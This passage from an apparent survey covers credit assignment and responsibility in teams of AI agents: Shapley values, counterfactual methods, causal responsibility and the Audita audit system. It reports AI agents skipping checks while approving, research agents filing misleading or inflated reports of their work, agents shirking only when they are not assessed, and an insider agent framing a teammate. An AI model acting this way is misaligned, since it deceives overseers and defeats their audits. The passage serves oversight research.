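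The proof covers the case where the operator sees the rewards but has no record of what each agent did. An operator who also logged the coin flips would soon see which coin matched the reward. But a log helps only if the agents vary what they do. If the planner in the team of four always writes a blank page, the log contains no other kind of plan to compare it with.

Ben-Gal and Tong also show that one number per agent can account for every group's value only if the agents never interact. Formally, agent $j$ must add the same amount whether or not agent $i$ is there:

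$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S).$$

This rule fails for the checkers. Once the solver is in place, the first checker adds 0.2 and the second adds nothing. Adding 0.6 for the solver and 0.2 for each checker gives 1.0, but the three together score 0.8. Shapley values don't predict the scores of smaller groups either, since the solver's is 0.733 but it scores 0.6 alone.

The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit for a team's joint work, but an operator who wants to shrink the team should run the smaller team to see how it performs.

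### The cost of running every group

Computing Shapley credit exactly requires evaluating every group with at least one member, and a team of $n$ agents has $2^n-1$ such groups. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) does this for three agents, which takes seven evaluations. Four agents need 15, ten need 1,023, and thirty need more than a billion. When outcomes involve luck, each group also has to run many times.

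The usual shortcut is to sample some of the orders. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes computing exact values for small teams and sampling for larger ones. Sampling works worst for redundant agents, because they add something in few of the orders. Each independent checker adds something in only one order in six, so a sample of ten random orders has a 16% chance of missing its contribution.

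The same proposal trains a model to predict an agent's contribution from the task, the agent's record and the team so far, before the system decides whether to call that agent. It also deducts what each agent costs to run. If the planner costs the equivalent of 0.01 per task, its Shapley value falls from 0 to −0.01, which is a better guide to whether the planner is worth keeping.

Yang and colleagues would save work by reusing the recorded run up to the missing agent's first turn. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and a stand-in takes the missing agent's turns. The stand-in may do nothing or be an older frozen model, and this choice affects the result. If the team has only one checker, its measured contribution is 0.2 when the stand-in does nothing and zero when the stand-in is an older model that checks equally well.

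*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents its credit as an approximation of the Shapley value, on the grounds that estimating every agent's credit fully is intractable. It masks one worker at a time and subtracts the resulting reward from the original, which gives a leave-one-out score for a single run. Each independent checker scores 0 under this method, though the Shapley value was meant to handle this case. *Market Regime Council* calculates Shapley credit, but then mixes it with equal weights and adjusts it further. A reader who sees "Shapley" in a report on an AI team should therefore check which groups of agents the researchers ran.

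### Difference rewards and COMA

Researchers first developed contribution scores for learned agents as training signals. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, wanted to control large collections of learning programs, where a shared reward is especially noisy. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied what others later called difference rewards:

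$$D_i = G(a)-G(a_{-i},c_i).$$

Here $G$ is the team's reward, $a$ is what all the agents did, $a_{-i}$ is what everyone except agent $i$ did, and $c_i$ is a fixed default action. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so any change in its behaviour that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount.

They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. If the default is to do nothing, the subtracted term is roughly the reward the team would have earned if the agent "had never existed", as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) puts it. But the calculation leaves everyone else's actions unchanged, so it would miss the goalkeeper's deterrent effect.

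In one early test, 168 agents each chose a night to visit a bar, and the total enjoyment depended on how crowded the bar was each night. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* reports that in one version, agents with the shared reward took 1,250 simulated weeks to find the best arrangement, five times as long as agents with the difference reward.

Wolpert and Tumer later found that doing nothing was usually a poor choice of default for training, and that comparing an agent's action with its average action gave a clearer signal. The ideal version, which they called the "aristocrat utility", subtracts the reward the team would expect if the agent acted as it usually does. They noted that the agent's usual behaviour changes as soon as it starts learning from the new reward, so the reward is soon out of date.

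Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, got around this with a method known as COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic sees the full situation $s$ and estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ for any combination of actions. Each agent then learns from

$$A_i = Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\bigr).$$

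The sum is the expected reward if the teammates' actions stay the same and agent $i$ draws a new action from its own policy. It doesn't depend on the agent's chosen action, so it is a valid baseline even though it changes as the policy does. The method needs no default action and no extra simulations. The critic takes the teammates' actions as an input and outputs a value for each of agent $i$'s possible actions at once. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic needs 10 outputs instead of 100,000.

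In StarCraft battles where each unit had a narrow field of view, COMA performed better on average than the other methods of its type that Foerster and colleagues tested. It was influential, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that few people use it now because newer methods tend to outperform it. It is also poorly suited to language models, because nobody can list every message a model might have written.

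COMA's score can't identify idle agents, however well it trains them. Suppose a team's only checker reads the answer 90% of the time, and the team's success rate is 0.8 when it reads and 0.6 when it doesn't. The baseline is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.6=0.78$, so reading scores 0.02 and skipping scores −0.18. Weighted by how often the checker does each, these scores average zero. The same is true of every agent, good or bad, because the baseline is the average over the agent's own behavior. Removing the checker would lower the success rate from 0.78 to 0.6, which means the checker adds 0.18.

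Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation*, were concerned about a different weakness. They consider a robot with two arms that must lift an object together. If both lift, the reward is $R$. If only one lifts, the robot loses $P$, and if neither does, it gets nothing. When the other arm is lazy with probability $p$, lifting is the worse choice if

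$$\frac{R}{P}<\frac{2p-1}{1-p}.$$

With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.3, an arm does better by staying still if the other is lazy more than about 81% of the time. This is quite likely early in training, because most random movements aren't lifts. Lifting will then appear harmful under any score based on the partner's current behavior. Liu and colleagues instead credit an arm with what it could add if its partner responded optimally, which improved learning on several such tasks. This score measures an arm's potential, so it would be misleading as a measure of its actual contribution.

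### Removing an agent or redrawing its output

Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish *removal*, in which the system runs without the agent, from *retention*, in which the agent stays but draws a new output from its current policy. Their example is a router, a program that picks one of several agents' answers. On one problem, it picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with 0.2. If agent 1 is removed, the team always uses agent 2's answer.

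For the last column of the table, we also assume that agent 1 gets this problem right in 70% of attempts and that the router's odds never change.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team's average reward | Agent 1's pay if only the chosen agent earns | Removing agent 1 | Redrawing agent 1's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.56 |

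When both answers are right, the team doesn't need agent 1, so its removal score is 0. Its redrawing score is still positive because this answer was better than its usual ones. Rewarding only the chosen agent gives that agent 0.8 for an answer the team could have got elsewhere. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that such a rule trains agents to be chosen, partly at their teammates' expense, unless their answers have no effect on the others' rewards.

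For training, redrawing has the advantage of working in any system, including a chain that stops if an agent is removed. For finding idle agents, it has the same defect as COMA. A planner that always writes a blank page and a solver that always gives the right answer would both score 0, because redrawing would produce the same output again.

Neither comparison changes the average direction of learning when it is used as a valid baseline. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the only possible benefit over the shared reward is less noise. This limits how much contribution signals can help with lazy agents. With less noise, the weaker football player would only have learned sooner to stop shooting. Reducing noise should help more with agents that become idle by chance.

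The researchers tested a removal score in maths experiments with teams of three and nine. Small language models answered in parallel, and a router chose one answer. Teams of three improved by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward and 3.4 with the removal score, a difference too small to support a conclusion. In teams of nine, the researchers gave identical copies of an agent different training signals, so the copies had the same teammates and the same chance events. The copy trained on the removal score beat the copy trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one fairly high learning rate, 4 of 10 shared-reward copies ended up more than five points worse than the untrained model, and none of the removal-score copies did.

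For one of the roles, the removal score's noise before training was 41% of the shared reward's in a team of three and 9% in a team of nine. But the router in the nine-agent test chose agents at random. With a router that had learned which agents to pick, the estimated removal score was about 15 times as noisy as the shared reward, because the estimate divides by each agent's probability of being picked, and a trained router can make some of those probabilities tiny. The agents also never saw one another's work, so the results may not carry over to agents that do, such as a planner and a solver.

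### Taking the Thinker away

Li and colleagues did test a chain. Their method, CCPO (Counterfactual Credit for Policy Optimization), has the Solver answer each problem twice, once after reading the Thinker's reasoning and once without it. The Thinker's credit is the difference:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}}-R_{\text{solo}}.$$

The credit is positive if the Solver succeeds only with help, 0 if it succeeds either way, and negative if the reasoning makes it fail where it would have succeeded alone. Li and colleagues don't give the Solver a matching score, because without the Solver there would be no answer. Instead, it learns from a mixture of the joint and solo results.

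The table compares CCPO to the shared reward on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The last column shows the CCPO-trained team's score on MATH500 when the researchers removed the Thinker after training.

| Model | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO | MATH500, Thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 | 56.4 |
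| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 | |

The large swings on AMC23 are only four to six problems, and they include both gains and losses. Another 7-billion-parameter model, trained with a different algorithm, did worse on MATH500 when CCPO was used, at 84.4% against 87.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO also benefited from extra computation. So the evidence that it trains better teams is weak, as Li and colleagues largely acknowledge.

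The last column is more useful for diagnosis because it gives the Thinker's leave-one-out contribution. This is 4.6 points for the smallest model and about 1.5 points, or seven to eight problems out of 500, for the other two. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the Solver uses the Thinker's reasoning. They may well be right, but an operator paying for both agents might conclude that the Thinker barely justifies its cost.

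Li and colleagues write that CCPO discourages free-riding because a Thinker that makes no difference gets no reward. But by their theorem, subtracting the solo result leaves the average update unchanged, so any such effect must come from less noise or from the way the method rescales its scores afterwards. Subtracting the solo result doesn't always reduce the noise. If the blank-page planner's team succeeds 80% of the time and the baseline is the average reward of 0.8, the planner's training signal has a variance of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$. If the baseline is instead one fresh run without the planner, the variance doubles to 0.32 when luck decides each run separately, but drops to 0 when the team always succeeds on the same problems, because the two runs always agree. Rerunning without the agent therefore helps most when the difficulty of the problem, rather than chance, decides the result.

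### Replaying a run from the middle

Deleting an agent's message can also confuse the agents that expected to read it. Suppose a solver has always received a plan, and its success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the plan is deleted, though it would have stayed at 0.8 if someone had told the solver to work alone. The planner would then get a credit of 0.3 only because the deletion confused the solver. *The Trace Is the State* proves that this kind of bias doesn't shrink with more runs, and lists Li and colleagues' method among those affected. The bias adds the same amount to the credit for every message the planner might have sent, so it doesn't affect which of them looks best, but it does affect comparisons between the planner and its teammates.

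The alternative it proposes, C3, is a form of counterfactual replay. The agent writes several alternatives to a recorded message from the same starting point, and the rest of the team finishes the run from each one. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other messages.

In a test with two agents, the researchers rated each message using 16 replays as a reference. They compared quicker ratings with this reference using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. C3 reached 0.69 with four replays per message. Two separate sets of 16 replays had a correlation of only 0.73, so there was little room to do better. A critic that learned from the same runs to predict each message's value reached 0.29, and up to four times as much data didn't close the gap. Once trained, the critic takes much less computation to use because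 it needs no replays, but these results give little reason to trust its ratings of individual messages.

Replay gives a fair comparison only if the trace holds everything that affects what happens next. *The Trace Is the State* distinguishes three cases. If the trace records tool results, memories and decisions about who acts next, and the replay restores them, the estimate is unbiased. If something is truly random, the replay can draw it again, which adds noise but no bias. If something hidden affects the outcome, the estimate may be biased. This can happen when a coding agent has changed a live database, because restoring the conversation doesn't restore the data.

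Message rankings were less reliable in longer chains, even when the trace was complete. The researchers split the replays of the opening agent's messages in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages alike. Agreement was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the opening agent's alternative messages led to almost equally good results in the longest chain, leaving almost nothing to rank. The opening agent may still have contributed. C3 redraws messages but never removes an agent, so it can't show whether messages that lead to equal results are all useful or all useless.

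A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives every message in a run the same credit and 69.3% for one that uses a critic. These are averages over five training runs, so they are more reliable than the CCPO results, but answers were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3's average gain over the untrained team on four test sets was 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the critic method. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the critic method, because a replay repeats only the later part of a run.

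### Influence on teammates

Measuring how much an agent affects the others requires no correct answers and no reruns with smaller teams. *The Trace Is the State* measures this influence as mutual information, the number of bits that one agent's message reveals about the next agent's response. A value near zero is a useful warning because it suggests that the next agent is ignoring the message.

As with Dr. MAMR's bonus, a high value doesn't show that the message helped. Suppose a planner tells the solver to use algebra on half the tasks and geometry on the other half, and the solver always obeys and succeeds 80% of the time with either method. The planner's influence is one bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, but its contribution is 0. If geometry worked less well than the method the solver would have chosen itself, the planner would have the same influence but do harm.

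*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) studies influence separately from correctness. Different language models play a game in which they have to settle on a shared convention, and no answer is better than another. The study doesn't test whether the same models would lead when there is a right answer. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) finds that an agent's influence in a discussion depends on its confidence, its communication behaviour and its agreement with the others' opinions. Confident agents can help a team if they are usually right, but their influence spreads mistakes when they are wrong.

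Low influence can be just as misleading. A planner that sends the same excellent checklist every time has no measurable influence, because a message that never varies carries no information, yet the solver might do much worse without it. Similarly, a checker might approve everything except one disastrous error in every thousand runs. Its verdict carries about 0.01 bits, roughly a hundredth as much as the algebra-or-geometry planner's message. If that error would lose as much value as a thousand ordinary successes add, the checker adds the value of one success per run on average.

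## Responsibility when several agents could have made the difference

Contribution scores are averages over many runs, but after a serious failure an operator usually wants to know which agents were responsible for it. Suppose the solver in the hypothetical team of four gives a wrong answer. Both checkers approve the answer without reading it, although either would have spotted the mistake by reading it, and the answer goes to a customer.

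### Why the but-for test can clear both checkers

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Whether a checker's approval meets this test depends on the rule for releasing answers. So far, one rejection has been enough to send an answer back. Either checker alone could therefore have stopped the error, so each approval is a but-for cause.

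Suppose the operator releases an answer as soon as one checker approves it, and both checkers approve a wrong answer. If either had rejected it, the other's approval would still have released it. Neither checker is therefore responsible under the but-for test, even though two careful checkers would have stopped the error.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) illustrates the same contrast with two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. If it takes both matches to burn the forest down, each arsonist is a but-for cause. If one match is enough, the fire is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause, and neither arsonist is a but-for cause.

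### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's theory deals with actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". It describes the event with variables and equations. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be 1 if the first and second checkers approve, and let $F$ be 1 if the error gets out. When one approval is enough,

$$F=\max(A_1,A_2),$$

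and when the release needs both approvals, $F=\min(A_1,A_2)$.

The original theory allows an investigator to apply the but-for test in a slightly different situation from the real one, within limits. If the second checker had rejected the answer, the first one's approval would have been decisive, so it counts as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made the limits stricter. Under this version, a set of acts is a cause if it meets three conditions:

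1. The acts and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the acts would have prevented the outcome, perhaps with some other facts held as they really were.
3. No smaller set of acts would do.

The third condition prevents "dropped a match and sneezed" from counting as the cause of a fire. When one approval is enough, neither approval alone meets the second condition, but the two together do, so each checker's approval is part of a cause.

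Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), turned this into a number. An act's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. An act that isn't a cause gets 0. When one approval is enough, the second checker's verdict would have to change before the first's mattered, so $k=1$ and each checker gets 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter gets 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters gets 1.

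The degree also applies to good outcomes, such as a successful catch. The table gives each checker's degree under both release rules.

| | Both approve and the error gets out | Both reject and the error is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One rejection sends the answer back | 1 | 1/2 |
| One approval releases the answer | 1/2 | 1 |

In the top row, two checkers can look redundant by their contribution scores even though each is fully responsible for a failure. Only one of them needs to catch a mistake, so one is unnecessary when both catch it, but either could have prevented the failure when both miss it. Chockler and Halpern suggest that designers use the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since the failure of a component with a degree of 1 for an outcome will change that outcome.

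The measure also fits human judgment fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which the measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how people assigned responsibility within groups.

In this theory, blame is separate from responsibility because it depends on what an agent could have expected beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

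A checker's expected and actual responsibility can be very far apart. Suppose one rejection is enough, the solver is wrong 40% of the time, and a careful reading would reveal half of its mistakes. Suppose also that the other checker catches 90% of the mistakes a reading would reveal. The expected responsibility for skipping a reading is then $0.4\times0.5\times0.1=0.02$. If a mistake that a reading would have revealed does get out, the checker's actual responsibility is 1.

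An agent's own expectations may also be the wrong standard for blame. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's dangerous side effect. The doctor's blame is zero by that standard, but it may be high if judged by what a competent doctor would have known.

### Preemption

Sometimes one cause takes effect before another that would have produced the same outcome. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so under the but-for test Suzy's throw was not a cause.

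The same thing could happen if two coding agents each sent a command to delete the same folder. The first command deletes it, and the second finds nothing there. A model that includes only the two commands treats this as overdetermination and gives each agent a responsibility of 1/2. Halpern avoids this in the rock-throwing example by adding variables for which rock hit the bottle. Here, the added variables would represent which command deleted the folder. The second command didn't delete anything. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the first command, the folder survives, so the first command is a cause. No similar change makes the second command a cause.

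The first agent's degree of responsibility is less clear. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1 if the investigator may imagine Billy throwing and missing. If a miss is too far-fetched because Billy has perfect aim, Suzy gets 1/2, because Billy's throw would have to change as well. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that such verdicts depend on the choice of model and are therefore partly subjective. An operator's trace has to record at least who sent each command and what it did.

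### Omission and duty

Shirking is often an omission, such as a check that an agent never made. The right way to test whether the omission mattered is to add the missing check and see whether the error would still have got out. Deleting the agent from the run can give the wrong answer. If a team needs approval from two checkers and one approved an answer without opening it, deleting that checker and its veto still lets the error out, even though a real check might have caught it.

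The investigator also has to run the skipped check on that particular answer. In the team of four, adding a checker to the solver raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.8, so a real check catches only half of the solver's mistakes. If the check would have missed this mistake, skipping it made no difference to the failure, though the checker still shirked.

Another problem with omissions is that too many of them count as causes. The planner could have read the answer too, and so could any idle program on the company's servers. If a rejection from any one of them would have stopped the error, each one's failure to check passes the but-for test. Holding only the checkers responsible makes sense only because checking was their job. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) handles similar difficulties by considering what would normally happen. An operator can address the problem more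 directly by writing down each agent's duties in advance.

Those duties need to be specific. A checker that approves everything fulfils a duty to "return a verdict", but may not fulfil a duty to recalculate each figure and report the results.

### Should responsibility add up to one?

The degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 in an 11–0 election and to 6 in a 6–5 election. An insurer dividing a bill, or a designer splitting a fixed penalty among agents, may object that these numbers are useless because they aren't shares of a whole.

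Degrees of responsibility need not add up to one, which is a good objection to using them as shares. But rescaling them to add up to one would remove information. Two careless checkers have degrees of 1/2 each when one approval releases an answer, and 1 each when one rejection stops it. Rescaling turns both cases into an even split, which hides that fixing one checker would have been enough only in the second. The Shapley value is more suitable for dividing a bill because the shares always add up to the total.

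A more serious weakness of using the degree of responsibility as a penalty is that adding careless agents lowers it for each of them, even though none behaves any better. If thirty checkers all approve an answer without reading it and one approval is enough, each has a degree of only 1/30. An operator who wants to discourage shirking has to penalize the breach of duty itself.

Even a rule that does add up has to give up something else. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied how to divide blame for a team's shortfall, meaning the gap between its average result and the best it could have achieved. They proved that no rule can meet all four of these requirements:

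- The blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Agents whose improvement would help every group equally get equal blame.
- An agent whose improvement would help no group gets no blame.
- An agent never gets more blame for switching to behaviour that leaves the team's result the same or better.

A team of two is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the team earns 1 if both agents work and 0 otherwise. If only the second agent is idle, the first has nothing to improve, so the second must get all the blame. If the first agent then stops working too, the result is still 0, so the last requirement keeps its blame at 0. But the agents are now in identical positions, so the first two requirements give each of them 1/2.

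The table compares three rules in this example. An agent's marginal blame is how much the team would improve if only that agent changed to its best behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation. This rule divides the improvement each possible group could make equally among the members who matter to some group's result, then averages the shares over the groups.

| | Only the second idle: first agent | Only the second idle: second agent | Both idle: each agent |
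|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Marginal blame | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average participation | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Marginal blame meets the last requirement, but it assigns no blame when both agents are idle. It can also assign more blame in total than the shortfall, as it did in an experiment with four agents, any one of which could have fixed the problem. Average participation never assigns more than the shortfall, but it leaves part of the shortfall unassigned and meets only a weaker form of the last requirement.

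That requirement is sensible as an incentive. In another experiment, one agent steered and a second could override it for a penalty. The Shapley value didn't assign the second agent the least blame when it responded best to its partner's true behaviour, so using it could discourage good decisions. But the requirement seems wrong for judging shirking, because an agent that stops working after a teammate has ruined the result would escape blame.

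Triantafyllou and colleagues add the requirement that an investigator's uncertainty about how the agents behave should never increase an agent's blame. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their tests, using a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically blamed at least one agent too much. Taking the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this, but assigned less total blame as uncertainty grew. They conclude that no rule is best for every purpose.

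Their work concerns average performance. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies actual causation to specific events in a run.

### How Audita investigates a failure

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine most of these ideas in a system for investigating failures in teams of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs its messages. Each message also lists the earlier messages it acts on and the change it is supposed to produce. The system regularly seals the record, so removing a message later leaves a detectable gap.

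After a failure, Audita traces the listed messages back from the harm and puts them through three steps:

1. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, such as one that a supervisor blocked in time.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of acts and omissions that would have prevented the harm if they had been different. It gives each a degree of $1/(|X|+|W|)$, where $|X|$ is the number of acts in the set and $|W|$ is the number of other facts held fixed. An agent's degree is the highest for any set it belongs to. The two careless checkers again get 1/2 each when one approval is enough.
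3. It tests each proposed cause by counterfactual replay and reports only those whose change would have reduced the risk of harm by a set margin.

Audita's report on each agent follows the structure of negligence law. It covers duty (what the agent had to do), breach (whether it failed to do it), causation (whether that failure made a difference) and harm (what damage resulted). Audita classes an agent as culpable only if it breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

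Keeping an agent's degree of responsibility separate from whether it breached a duty means that a skipped check counts as a breach even if the check would have missed the error. In one of Du and Chen's test cases, a robot injures someone because a supervisor never sends a required stop command. The supervisor and the agent that told the robot to move each have a degree of responsibility of 1, since either could have prevented the injury, but only the supervisor breached a duty.

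### What Audita assumes

The system assumes that investigators can rerun the agents exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key.

Hosted language models often violate the first assumption because the same input can produce different outputs, so Audita has to rerun a case many times and report a statistical result. Du and Chen tested the second assumption by leaving 31% of the coordination unrecorded. Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility on average but never assigned any agent too much.

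If part of the record is missing, the system reports the degree of responsibility as a range. Suppose two commands were each enough to cause the harm and someone deletes one of them from the record. The other command's degree becomes "between 1/2 and 1", because the remaining evidence can't rule out that it was the only cause. Forged messages failed the signature check, so they didn't change the verdict. On an unsigned copy of the record, the same forgeries led the system to blame an innocent agent in all 450 trials.

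Signatures can't stop an insider from misbehaving under its own name. The insider can make its harmful act depend on an innocent teammate's ordinary message. The harm then wouldn't have happened without that message, so an accurate replay will show that the teammate was a cause. In 600 simulated attacks, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time.

Audita never found the innocent teammate culpable, because culpability requires a breach in the agent's own signed conduct. It can also compare the insider's behaviour with a standard declared for the insider's role and identify what made the teammate's message decisive. If an operator treats causal involvement as guilt, without a separate test for breach, an insider can frame an innocent teammate.

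### The test results

Du and Chen tested Audita on a language-model team with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier. The team worked on school maths problems with some planted faults. They also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents based partly on 42 public accident records. The table shows each method's average error, the distance between the responsibility it assigned and the correct answer.

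| Method | Maths team | CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| But-for scoring of one act at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without access to the right maths answers | 0.159 | |

Du and Chen define the correct answer on CulpaBench using the same degrees and duties that Audita uses. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that it computes them accurately, but not that they are the right way to assign responsibility.

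The maths results mostly show how much the duties matter. Without them, Audita had the same error as simple but-for scoring, so grading the causes gave no overall advantage there. The other methods had no information about duties, although the correct answers depended on them. With the smallest model, though, the Shapley value had a lower error than the full system (0.041 compared with 0.111).

In 138 of the maths team's 145 failures, a solver made an error and the aggregator failed to perform a duty that would have stopped it. Both were responsible, so any method that names a single culprit leaves one of them out.

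CulpaBench's preemption cases are also easier than the Suzy and Billy case. In CulpaBench, something blocks one command before another does the harm, so removing the harmful command prevents the accident, and but-for scoring makes no mistakes. A harder test would include a backup command that takes effect only if the first one is missing.

Judging by the accident records, omissions deserve the most attention. Eleven of the 42 accidents involved a missing safeguard, and another seven were unexpected start-ups during maintenance, which Du and Chen model as a missing stop command. None of the 42 involved two failures that were each sufficient alone. Such overdetermination may be more common among AI agents, especially when several copies of one model make the same mistake, but these records provide no evidence either way.

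### Limits of a duty-based verdict

Culpability depends heavily on how the operator writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the culpability finding changed in 69.8% of cases. A verdict therefore means little without the standard used to reach it.

A further limit is that a solver can follow every rule, reason consistently and still give a wrong answer that does harm. Du and Chen prove that no test based only on the record can clear every agent that fulfilled its duties and also catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. To catch every wrong answer, the auditor would need to know the correct answers.

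Search time may also be a problem, since it roughly doubles with each additional act that might be a cause. The search took 0.92 seconds for a case with eight such acts and 62 seconds for one with fourteen, so runs with hundreds of messages would need a faster method.

Hidden shirking is hard to detect mainly because a signature proves who sent an approval but not that the sender read anything. Requiring agents to post a fresh calculation with every approval would help, because a missing calculation is visible in the record even when the answer is right.

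## What an audit can establish

An operator can audit a working team for agents that don't contribute, without waiting for a failure. The operator can first compare what each agent did with what it was supposed to do, then change the team or its instructions to see what happens. The table lists six steps, and each leaves gaps that another has to cover.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
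|---|---|---|
| Write down each role's duties | Empty roles, and work that belongs to nobody | Whether an agent does its duty |
| Compare claimed work with tool records | Skipped work and false reports of work | Work done without a tool, and tool calls made for show |
| Run the agent alone and in the team | Social loafing and inability | An agent that holds back in both settings |
| Remove agents singly and in groups | Null, redundant and harmful agents | Why an agent adds nothing, and rare but valuable catches |
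| Replay chosen decisions | Copying, and skipped checks that changed a result | Effects of anything the replay can't restore |
| Vary whether agents expect individual assessment | Shirking that depends on assessment | An agent that recognises the audit |

### Duties and claims of work

Each written duty should name a record the work will leave, such as a checker's recalculated figures. Who is at fault also depends on the duties. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts labelled the agent or component responsible for each. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier that should have caught it lets it through, under their labelling rules the verifier is responsible, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. An auditor who looked only for the earliest mistake would blame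 the agent that invented the fact.

Once the duties are clear, the auditor can compare what agents say they did with their tool records. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) automates a comparison of this kind for agents that carry out research projects. One language model reads a run's record piece by piece and flags possible violations. Another model, from a different company, checks each one against the evidence and searches for any that the first model missed. On 60 expert-annotated runs, 87.1% of the system's findings matched a violation the experts had marked, and the system found 83.3% of the marked violations.

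The researchers then applied the system to 300 new runs. It reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in 299 of the runs. Misleading reports of the research and inflated claims about its contribution made up 57.6% of the violations. These agents weren't working in teams, and a misleading report doesn't always mean the agent skipped work. Still, an auditor who relied on the agents' own summaries would often have been misled.

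### Visible checks and real checks

Tool records are better evidence than summaries, but a program that reads them can also misjudge whether an agent checked its work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave language models school maths problems and a calculator that returned a plausible wrong number 15% of the time. The instructions didn't mention that the calculator might be wrong. An automatic label counted any repeat of an earlier calculation as a check.

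A human reviewer agreed with that label on 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. The reviewer found no real check in 75 runs, so labelling every run "no check" would have produced more agreement. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the label marked a repeated calculation as a check when it wasn't one, for example because the model was stuck in a loop. Two other people who labelled runs without seeing the automatic results agreed with each other no better than the reviewer agreed with the label, so real checking may be hard for anyone to recognise from a record.

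The label also missed silent corrections. If the calculator returned 29 instead of 30, a model might carry on with 30 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. Claude Opus 4.8 did something like this in 260 of the 460 cases where the record showed which value it had used. An auditor who counted repeated calculations would conclude that the model had checked nothing, although it had caught the mistake.

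A missing tool call is a breach only if the agent was required to make the call. The agent may have thought about the answer without making a call, or made one and ignored the result.

### Planted errors

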